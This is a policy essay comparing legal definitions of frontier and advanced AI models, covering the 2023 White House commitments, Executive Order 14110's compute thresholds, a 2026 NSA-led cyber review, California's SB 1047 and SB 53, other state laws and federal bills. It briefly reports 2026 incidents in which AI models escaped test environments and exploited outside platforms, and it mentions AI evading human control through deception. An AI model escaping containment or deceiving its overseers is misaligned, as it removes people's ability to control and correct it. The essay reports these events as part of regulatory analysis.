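Suppose a country turned the Code's third action into law and fined developers of advanced AI systems that failed to publish a transparency report. A small company has fine-tuned a freely available model to read X-rays, which its system does better than any other, though it can do little else. The company argues that the system isn't advanced because it is far less capable than the leading chatbots. The regulator replies that it is the most advanced system of its kind and is based on a foundation model. Both readings fit the Code's wording,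 so before building the system the company could not have known which one a court would prefer. A large developer whose model ranked fifth in the world could exploit the same ambiguity to avoid publishing a report.

Guidance can have similar effects without a statute. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examines five documents on AI in financial services, mostly from regulators, none of which creates a statutory duty. It nevertheless classes 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable, because a bank that ignores its supervisor's advice can expect questions about it. If a financial regulator told banks to follow the voluntary Hiroshima Code, they would need to know which of their systems the Code covered.

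The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, the one binding international treaty on AI, opened for signature in September 2024. It uses the OECD's definition of an AI system and applies to AI in general, so its drafters did not have to decide what counts as advanced. As a result, it contains no duties specific to the most capable models. A government that wants such duties can still put "advanced AI" in the title of its law, provided that the law or a regulation under it defines the term before any fines apply.

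## Three definitions from the White House, 2023 to 2026

The White House issued a definition of the most capable AI models in the same week that the G7 agreed on its code. It was the second White House definition in just over three months, and a third followed in June 2026. The three use different terms and different kinds of test.

| Date | Term | Test | Who applies the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Models beyond the "current industry frontier" | More powerful overall than any released model | The companies |
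| October 2023 | Dual-use foundation model | Large, versatile and potentially dangerous; for reporting, more than 10^26 operations in training | The companies, under the Commerce Department's technical conditions |
| June 2026 | Covered frontier model | "Advanced cyber capabilities", on classified benchmarks | The National Security Agency |

### The industry frontier of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The eight promises in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting publicly on what new models can and cannot do. Where a promise mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".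 The text names five models as reference points: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

To be covered, a new model had to outperform every released model, so GPT-4 set the bar for text and naming weaker models made no difference. Ee and O'Brien (2023), in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought the announcement notable for explicitly targeting frontier models, but no model already on the market was within its scope. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (Scharre, Depp and Fist, 2023), Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, pointed out that the commitments would not apply even to a future model that equalled GPT-4. Specialised systems also seemed to be out of scope. Fist wanted rules for those too, but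 thought voluntary promises would be almost impossible to obtain because so many organisations can build such systems.

The word "current" has the same ambiguity as "today's" in the Bletchley Declaration. If it means July 2023, the commitments cover even cheap models by 2026, since many of them outperform GPT-4. If it means the day a model comes out, they cover only models more powerful than any already released. The list of named models suggests the first reading, but "currently released models" fits either. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, so the ambiguity was bound to matter. The text also sets no test for "overall more powerful", so a company whose new model was better than GPT-4 at programming but worse at translation had to decide for itself whether the commitments applied.

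The restriction to record-breaking models suits some of the promises better than others. It makes sense for tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, since the most capable model is the most likely to have a new dangerous ability. The companies also promised to label AI-generated images and sound from systems within scope, but a fake photograph can mislead people even if a better image generator exists. Meta released its language model Llama 2 in the week of the announcement. According to Paul Scharre, also of the think tank, a version without safeguards appeared online within a day. Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, so it would have been out of scope.

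In September 2023 the administration published a second version, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (White House, 2023), which compares a new model with the most advanced one "produced by the company making the commitment". This wording can cover new models from companies that trail the leaders. If a company's best model scored 60 on a general test and the industry's best scored 80, a new model from that company scoring 65 would be in scope under the September text but not under the July one. If the leading company released a second model scoring 79, it would be out of scope under both.

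One of the July promises was to establish or join a forum for sharing safety standards. Later that month four of the seven companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, which defined frontier models in much the same way.

### What "dual-use" added to "foundation model"

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies developing "dual-use foundation models" report their training plans, who held the finished models and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests.

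"Dual-use" is an established term for goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. It fits AI models well, because a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for criminals to exploit.

The definition starts with Stanford's wording, a model trained on broad data that generally uses self-supervision. It then requires the model to be "applicable across a wide range of contexts", whereas Stanford had written that developers could adapt it to a wide range of tasks. The order stresses breadth more than the model's role as a base for other products. These elements would exclude a model trained only on weather records but include BERT.

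The next element, at least "tens of billions of parameters", excludes BERT and sets a minimum size, which Stanford's definition lacked. The minimum is imprecise because "tens of billions" could start at ten billion or twenty billion.

The last element is the one that justifies the adjective "dual-use". The model must perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples:

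- making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception

Anderljung and colleagues had listed nearly the same three dangers in *Frontier AI Regulation* that July. The meaning of "dual-use foundation model" was therefore close to the danger-based definition of frontier AI, although it used Stanford's term "foundation model" and added a minimum size.

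A model also qualifies if someone could "easily" modify it to perform such tasks, whether or not it has safeguards. Training a chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents would not exempt it, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals. The order does not specify how much work counts as easy. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the whole definition as dependent on subjective evaluations. The definition would have been hard to apply to a reporting duty that began when a company merely showed an intention to develop such a model.

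### The origin of 10^26

The order therefore added a simple interim test for reporting. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences. The order counted integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) as well as floating-point ones, presumably so that companies could not avoid the threshold by changing the number format.

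The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. *Frontier AI Regulation* had used the figure as an example of a compute threshold three months earlier and is a likely source, though the order does not cite it. The figure is about four and a half times Gupta and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4, which suggests that the White House was aiming at the next generation of models.

Companies also had to report any cluster of machines in one data centre, linked by a fast network, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would need about 320,000 of the A100 chips described earlier. At its theoretical maximum speed, it would complete 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

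The order also used 10^26 in a planned rule that would require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a model that might be useful for cyberattacks. The interim test for such a model required both 10^26 operations and a cluster of the size just described, so a customer could avoid it by training for longer on a smaller cluster.

The broad definition and the interim test cover different models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 20 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10^24 operations. It is large enough for the broad definition and might be dangerous, but its training compute is less than 2% of the interim test's threshold. A protein model with 7 billion parameters passes 10^23 operations after about 2.4 trillion tokens and would have to be reported, although it has too few parameters for the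 broad definition and protein sequences are arguably not "broad data".

The Commerce Department could have corrected such mismatches. The order required it to define the technical conditions, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. The department could use measures other than compute.

### Repeal

The definition ended when Donald Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025, as he had promised in his campaign. He objected to the order as a whole, which his platform called a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", and his objection did not depend on the term "dual-use foundation model". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), from a think tank critical of Trump, replies, also without relying on the term, that Biden's order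 contained only two main kinds of regulation for AI and cloud companies.

AGORA now lists the order as defunct. Its repeal ended the reporting duty it had created and its instruction to the Commerce Department to keep the test up to date. The interim number, 10^26, remains in use because California's 2025 law and the state laws modelled on it adopted it, but the Commerce Department is no longer required to revise it.

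### "Covered frontier model" in June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered unsuitable for general release because it was too good at finding unknown software flaws. *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (Cravath, 2026) reports that Trump was expected to sign an order on such models in May but abruptly withdrew it. He signed a narrower version on 2 June. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the two notable changes were that the new version cut the government's early access to a model from up to 90 days to up to 30 and gave the Secretary of Commerce a consulting role. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days of early access.

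The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not use the term "dual-use" or set a compute threshold. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The process is also meant to determine how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order does not specify any benchmark or score.

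Under the order, the director of the NSA determines the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and others. The order is less clear about who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reads the order as giving both decisions to the NSA director, and objects that no outsider would catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the tests, while the agencies keep the final decision.

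Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to create a licensing requirement. Just Security, which dismisses the term "frontier models" as tech jargon, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute.

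Declining the review may still be risky for a company. Ten days after the order, the government, citing national security, directed Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a newly released public version with more safeguards. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June. It did not impose them under the order, but the Center for American Progress argues that such actions make the review "voluntary" in name only. If so, the definition matters almost as much as it would in a binding law.

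The order's definition is also narrower than Biden's. A model that was poor at finding software flaws but could guide a novice through making a biological virus would fit the 2023 description, yet it would fail a test of cyber capability.

### The criteria smaller developers cannot see

The June order requires only the benchmarking process to be classified. The White House separately decided not to publish the voluntary framework, which it finished in August and presented to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes reports that the framework covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the last two criteria had no clear definition.

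According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of these discussions. These developers therefore cannot check whether a planned model would qualify. Some developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do not know whether they may submit one. They worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

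*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also describes the reported exemption for open models. The exemption may help some of these firms by sparing them a review while they try to catch up, but it is hard to reconcile with the order's purpose. A model's ability to find software flaws does not depend on whether its developer publishes the weights, and published weights are harder to withdraw. The exemption would also cover the Chinese open-weight models that Nolan describes as close to the American frontier. Gao (2026), writing in Chinese for the business news outlet Yicai, reports that officials presented the exemption as applying for now.

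In August several senators wrote to the administration to request the public process and standards for deciding when a frontier model is risky enough to restrict, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). On 9 September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things the public did not know.

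Outsiders have to guess which models the order covers. The Center for American Progress describes covered frontier models in the words of the Seoul commitments, as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But the order's test is cyber capability, so it may cover different models.

### Predictability, updating and gaming

The interim test of 10^26 operations is the only one of the three definitions under which a developer can know before training whether it is covered. A laboratory that planned a run of 8 × 10^25 operations, hoping to produce the world's best model for finding software flaws, could be certain that it had nothing to report under that test. To find out whether the July 2023 commitments covered the model, it would have to finish training, compare the model with its rivals and decide what "overall" meant.

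Under the June 2026 order, the laboratory would have to ask the government. An official answer about one model is more certain than anyone's reading of a written definition. However, the laboratory has to disclose its plans to get that answer, and it cannot safely apply the answer to its next model without knowing the reasons behind it. R Street's Adam Thierer, who favours light regulation, expects the arrangement to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's.

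The NSA's threshold is the easiest of the three to update because the agency can change it without publishing anything, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has. The July 2023 definition updates automatically only if "current" means the day of release. The Commerce Department could have replaced 10^26 by regulation, within the limits on agencies' power to define terms. But a test based on an executive order lasts only as long as the order, and Biden's was in force for less than fifteen months.

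Companies could game all three tests. A company could avoid the July 2023 commitments by waiting for a rival to release an equally good model first. Under Biden's order, it could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, or train a protein model on slightly more text than biological data, which would raise the threshold from 10^23 to 10^26. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes training compute as harder to manipulate than other technical measures, but warns of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it.

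The best argument for the NSA's secrecy is that it makes the test harder to game. A developer that doesn't know the questions cannot train a model to score just below the threshold. It could still weaken the model's cyber skills in the version it submits, or test the model without the tools that make it effective. Americans for Responsible Innovation had advised the White House in May to select developers for review instead of individual models, because a system's abilities also depend on the surrounding software and the compute available to it. A developer could also avoid review by declining to take part or, if the reported exemption is accurate, by publishing the model's weights.

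The NSA could publish its criteria, including which abilities it measures and roughly how capable a covered model must be, while keeping the test problems classified. Examination boards similarly publish the syllabus and the pass mark but keep the questions confidential until the day of the exam. Publishing the criteria would tell hostile governments something about what the agency considers dangerous, but it would let a small developer judge whether its next model was likely to be covered.

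## California's "frontier model" and the states that copied it

Biden's definition rested on an executive order, so Trump could end it by signing another, but a state statute is harder to undo. California's legislators were working on a statute in 2024, while Biden's order was still in force, and they used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed their first bill, SB 1047, that September. A year later he signed a less demanding one, SB 53, and New York and Illinois have since adopted its definition of a frontier model.

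### "Covered model" in SB 1047

SB 1047 applied to "covered models", a term that means only "models the bill covers". Unlike "foundation", "general-purpose" and "frontier", "covered" doesn't describe the technology, so nobody can mistake its legal meaning for an ordinary one. "Frontier" appeared in the bill's title and in the name of a planned supervisory body, the Board of Frontier Models, but "covered model" was the term that determined who had duties.

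In May 2024, the State Senate passed a version that covered a model if it met either of two tests, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes in full. A model met the first if its training took more than 10^26 operations. It met the second if its training took enough computation that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

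The second test was meant to keep the bill up to date as better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given ability. The definition is still fixed, because the standard of comparison stays in 2024 however good later models become. The standard was also an awkward choice, because in 2024 a developer would have had to compare its planned model with one that nobody outside a laboratory could test. The first model to pass 10^26 was Grok 3, released in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

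Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the ability test and added a minimum training cost. Training had to take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer would estimate the cost from average cloud computing prices at the start of training.

The price threshold made no difference at first, since that much computation cost more than $100 million anyway, but it would have mattered as computation became cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million in 2024 and a quarter as much in 2029, a company could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $50 million in 2029. Another company with a better algorithm might need only 3 × 10^25 operations, costing $7.5 million, to match what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024.

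| Hypothetical model in 2029 | SB 1047, May 2024 | SB 1047, final version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $50 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 3 × 10^25 operations, $7.5 million, as good as a 10^26 model of 2024 | Covered | Not covered |

The May version covered any model that met either test, which guards against under-inclusion. It would have covered the efficient model despite its low training compute. The final version covered only models that met both tests, so it would have exempted the $50 million model despite its high training compute. Requiring both tests avoids over-inclusion by sparing developers who can train large models cheaply once such models are common.

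Each version avoids the error that the other makes. By 2029, a model that matches the best of 2024 may be ordinary, but the May version would still cover it. The final version would exempt a powerful model just because computing had become cheap, although the price of training doesn't affect what a model can do.

California's Government Operations Agency could have corrected only part of this. *SB 1047* required the agency to update the definition every year from 2027, subject to approval by the Board of Frontier Models. But the bill let it change only the compute thresholds and fixed the $100 million cost threshold in statute. If the agency had lowered the main compute threshold to 10^25, the efficient model would have met it but still been exempt, because it cost only $7.5 million.

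### How the rival names became layers

In 2024 Newsom convened a group of researchers to advise the state, and in June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025). The report lists Rishi Bommasani as one of two lead writers and Percy Liang as a senior adviser. Both had helped to coin "foundation model" at Stanford four years earlier. SB 53 built on the report, according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The law defines a "frontier model" as a type of "foundation model".

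The California Legislature's *SB 53* defines a foundation model in nearly the same words that the European Parliament proposed in 2023 and the EU later abandoned. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the other three definitions, each narrower than the one before.

| Layer | Test | Example of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Broad training data, general output, adaptable to many tasks | A weather model, however large |
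| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | BERT |
| Frontier developer | A person who trains a frontier model and uses, or intends to use, that much computation on it | A firm that only fine-tunes someone else's model |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | A start-up with few sales |

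The EU and Britain had each replaced "foundation model" with another term. California could keep it alongside "frontier model" because "foundation" excludes narrow systems and "frontier" excludes small ones. "Large" separates companies by their financial resources.

SB 53 requires all frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Only large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The start-up with the $50 million model would therefore have some duties under SB 53, but the final version of SB 1047 would have exempted it completely.

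Both bills use a dollar threshold to protect smaller companies, but SB 1047 based it on the cost of the model and SB 53 bases it on the developer's revenue. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford lawyers and safety staff, but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A young company could spend several billion dollars of its investors' money on the most capable model in the world and not have to publish a framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

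Unlike "covered model", the term "frontier model" ordinarily refers to the most capable models, but the law defines it only by breadth and training compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. The ones that advanced the frontier are frontier AI in the sense of the Seoul commitments but not frontier models under California law.

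### How later training counts

Under SB 53, a model's training compute includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it heavily to improve models' programming and mathematical abilities.

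If a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the first training run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, California counts both, and the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. Heim and Koessler would count only the first run, which would put the model below the threshold. California's method prevents a company from escaping the law by moving computation to a later stage of training.

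The total also carries over when a developer updates a model. A model that starts at 9.5 × 10^25 operations and receives updates of 2 × 10^24 each becomes a frontier model at the third update, even if that update hardly changes what it can do. The rule has this drawback, but it doesn't require anyone to measure a model's ability.

The rule works less well when two companies contribute. If one publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25, the total is again 1.1 × 10^26, so the finished model appears to meet the definition of a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself use, or intend to use, enough computation to pass the threshold, and neither company did. On a plain reading, the model would have no frontier developer, and nobody would have to publish anything about it.

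SB 1047 was stricter with such companies in one respect. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model. This compute threshold was a little under a third of 10^26 operations, close to the proportion the European Commission later chose for modified models. SB 53 has no such separate threshold. Its absence is probably welcome to most firms that adapt published models, but it also spares a firm with the money to make a large model considerably more dangerous.

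### A fixed number with a moving purpose

The Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and recommend changes so that "frontier model" applies to "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The number in California's definition therefore stays the same until someone changes it, but the purpose of changing it is to keep up with the best models.

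Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) explains that the Legislature, not the department, must adopt any new definition. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Amendments replaced that power with the department's annual recommendations, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. The amendments also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

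The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had foreseen this problem in comments to the state's expert group in April 2025. It argued that any threshold will turn out to cover too much, too little or both, so a law needs a way to update it. It also warned that California would probably leave out such a mechanism unless someone influential pushed for it. The annual review is better than nothing, but its recommendations don't change the threshold unless they are enacted.

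There is already evidence that the compute threshold is both too broad and too narrow. The Center for Data Innovation cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick uses the term "scope creep" for the danger that the law will cover models that are no longer at the frontier. Some of the most capable models are efficient enough to fall below the threshold. Raising it to exclude ordinary large models would also exclude more of these efficient ones, while lowering it to include them would also cover many models that are nowhere near the frontier.

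A test of ability might serve the department's aim better, but the criteria for its review make one hard to recommend. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on all three criteria, but ability fails the first.

It must also consider thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and align with any definition that federal law adopts, as far as this is consistent with the act's purposes. A bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives uses California's definition, according to the Center for Data Innovation. If the bill passed unchanged, California would have a statutory reason to keep its threshold because Congress had copied it.

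### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally resembled the final version of SB 1047, combining a similar compute threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million. Unlike California's laws, it also explicitly covered models distilled from larger ones. In March 2026 the state amended the act to remove the cost minimum and the distillation provision and adopt California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

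The amendment broadens New York's category in one respect and narrows it in another. Without the cost floor, the act can cover a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $50 million, which the original version would have exempted. Because the amendment also removes the clause on distillation, a small model can fall outside the act even if it has much of a frontier model's ability.

Losing the distillation clause is the more serious change if the purpose is to reduce danger. The Center for Data Innovation points out that developers can also shrink a capable model in other ways, such as pruning, which removes parts of the network that contribute little. Reasoning models use much of their computation while answering questions, which doesn't count as training. Two models with the same abilities can therefore face different rules.

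Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition as California and New York, and its main addition is a heavier duty on developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. All three states would call the same model a frontier model, but its developer may have to undergo an audit in one state and only publish documents in another.

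Because the three states share a definition, a company can count its training compute once and know where it stands in all of them. Any mistake in the definition also applies in all three. If California's Legislature lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, the laws of New York and Illinois would not automatically follow, and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be a frontier model only in California. If the threshold became outdated, each state would therefore have to either keep it or set one that differs from the others.

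### California's review in 2026

California reconsidered its law sooner than the annual timetable required. In 2026 AI models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Pho (2026) reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 did not cover the first of these hacks. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, called the gap a mistake.

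McCandlish blamed the compute threshold for one such gap. According to IT之家, he said that relying on 10^26 operations alone had left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face out of scope, and that Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. A lower threshold might not have been enough, because the state laws are mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, which the Center for Data Innovation summarises as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. A frontier model can cause an incident too small to trigger some of the law's duties.

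Newsom responded to the incidents in September with an executive order that asked for new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) said the order revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The Government Operations Agency, which the bill would have put in charge of the threshold, wrote the resulting report with advice from four outside experts and the state's emergency services office.

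The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its recommendations, published on 18 November:

- the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment
- companies should report more incidents and maintain verified procedures for shutting down their models, which the state could order them to do in an emergency
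- the state should be able to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

None of these recommendations sets a new compute threshold. The first might make the threshold less important, since "all AI companies" would include a firm whose models use far less than 10^26 operations. But requiring independent testing at every stage would put a very heavy burden on a company that sells a small translation program, so a bill based on the recommendation would probably need some lower limit. Legislators would then have to define again what the law covers, and the definition would matter more.

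The Department of Technology is reviewing the definition separately. It accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, and its first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The November report therefore proposed obligations for powerful developers before the department had advised the Legislature on which developers the law should call "frontier".

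### How much precision a transparency law needs

The American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market think tank, is fairly positive about the three state laws. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, a legislature should first make companies disclose and keep to their safety commitments, without telling them how to build their models.

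This is also an argument for tolerating a rough definition. If California's definition wrongly covers a small developer, the firm has to publish a transparency report, which is a minor burden. The argument is weaker for Illinois, where a company in the top category will have to pay for an annual audit, and weaker still for California's proposed shutdown powers.

Under-inclusion is harder to excuse. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 is meant to resolve a dilemma. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence about the risks, and gives officials ways to check it. Lawmakers can use that evidence when they write later laws.

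A threshold that excludes capable models undermines this plan. California would receive reports about large models but much less information about efficient ones, so it would have trouble telling whether the efficient ones were dangerous enough to include. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 mentions potential future risks from smaller systems and recommends further legislation. But the law does not require developers of smaller models to publish the same reports, so legislators would have to learn about those risks from researchers, journalists or incidents.

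The Carnegie team considers the choice of which companies to cover one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. It also wants the state to improve independent evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents. The team's support for the basic approach is not independent, since its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 report that first proposed it. Another of the team's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led that report and now works at Anthropic.

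## The 2026 dispute in Washington over where the frontier begins

By the end of July 2026, California, New York and Illinois shared a legal definition of "frontier model", but Congress had not adopted one. Two House proposals used the states' threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic wanted Congress to set it at 10^25, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former "AI czar", objected that a threshold that low would burden start-ups. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS, observes that disagreements over definitions and scope may look small but have often been a serious obstacle to legislation.

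### Three proposals

On 4 June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It defines foundation and frontier models almost exactly as California does, and counts later training the same way. But a company is a "frontier developer" only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists this revenue test among the draft's main departures from the state laws. A "large frontier developer" must have more than $500 million in revenue, as in California.

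Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a formal bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the 10^26 threshold but removes the revenue test from the lowest tier and adds spending tests to the higher ones. Each tier's duties include those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report serious incidents |
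| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

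A start-up that trained the world's best model with 3 × 10^26 operations, but had sold only $20 million of services, would have no duties as a frontier developer under the June draft. The July bill would require it to publish a transparency report.

Anthropic (2026) also published its proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, in June. The title uses "advanced AI" and the text mostly uses "frontier AI", but neither term determines who has obligations. Those apply to a "Covered Developer", a company that develops models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP to train and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would have to publish safety plans and twice-yearly risk reports, and let independent evaluators examine their models.

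The word "or" makes the framework broader than the House bill in one respect. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion in three years and sold nothing would meet Anthropic's spending test, so the framework would cover it once it trained a large enough model. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would remain in the lowest tier however much it spent, because the higher tiers also require revenue.

Anthropic had accepted the higher compute threshold a year earlier, when it endorsed California's SB 53. It called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that the threshold might not cover some powerful models. The framework also allows for a later test based on capabilities, in case dangerous models become cheaper to train.

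OpenAI had published a rival federal proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for specifying preemption (the overriding of state laws by federal law) in far more detail than its threshold definitions.

Preemption makes the choice of federal definition more important. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reporting. If courts applied that bar to developers below 10^26 operations too, states could not impose new duties of this kind on them. The federal official in charge could not extend the Act to them either, because the bill allows that official only to raise the thresholds.

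### Sacks's objection

In October Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. Sacks responded on X by asking "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post.

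Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, roughly a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25. He argued that the threshold would therefore cover developers of much less capable systems, and that compliance costs would hurt them more than the richest laboratories.

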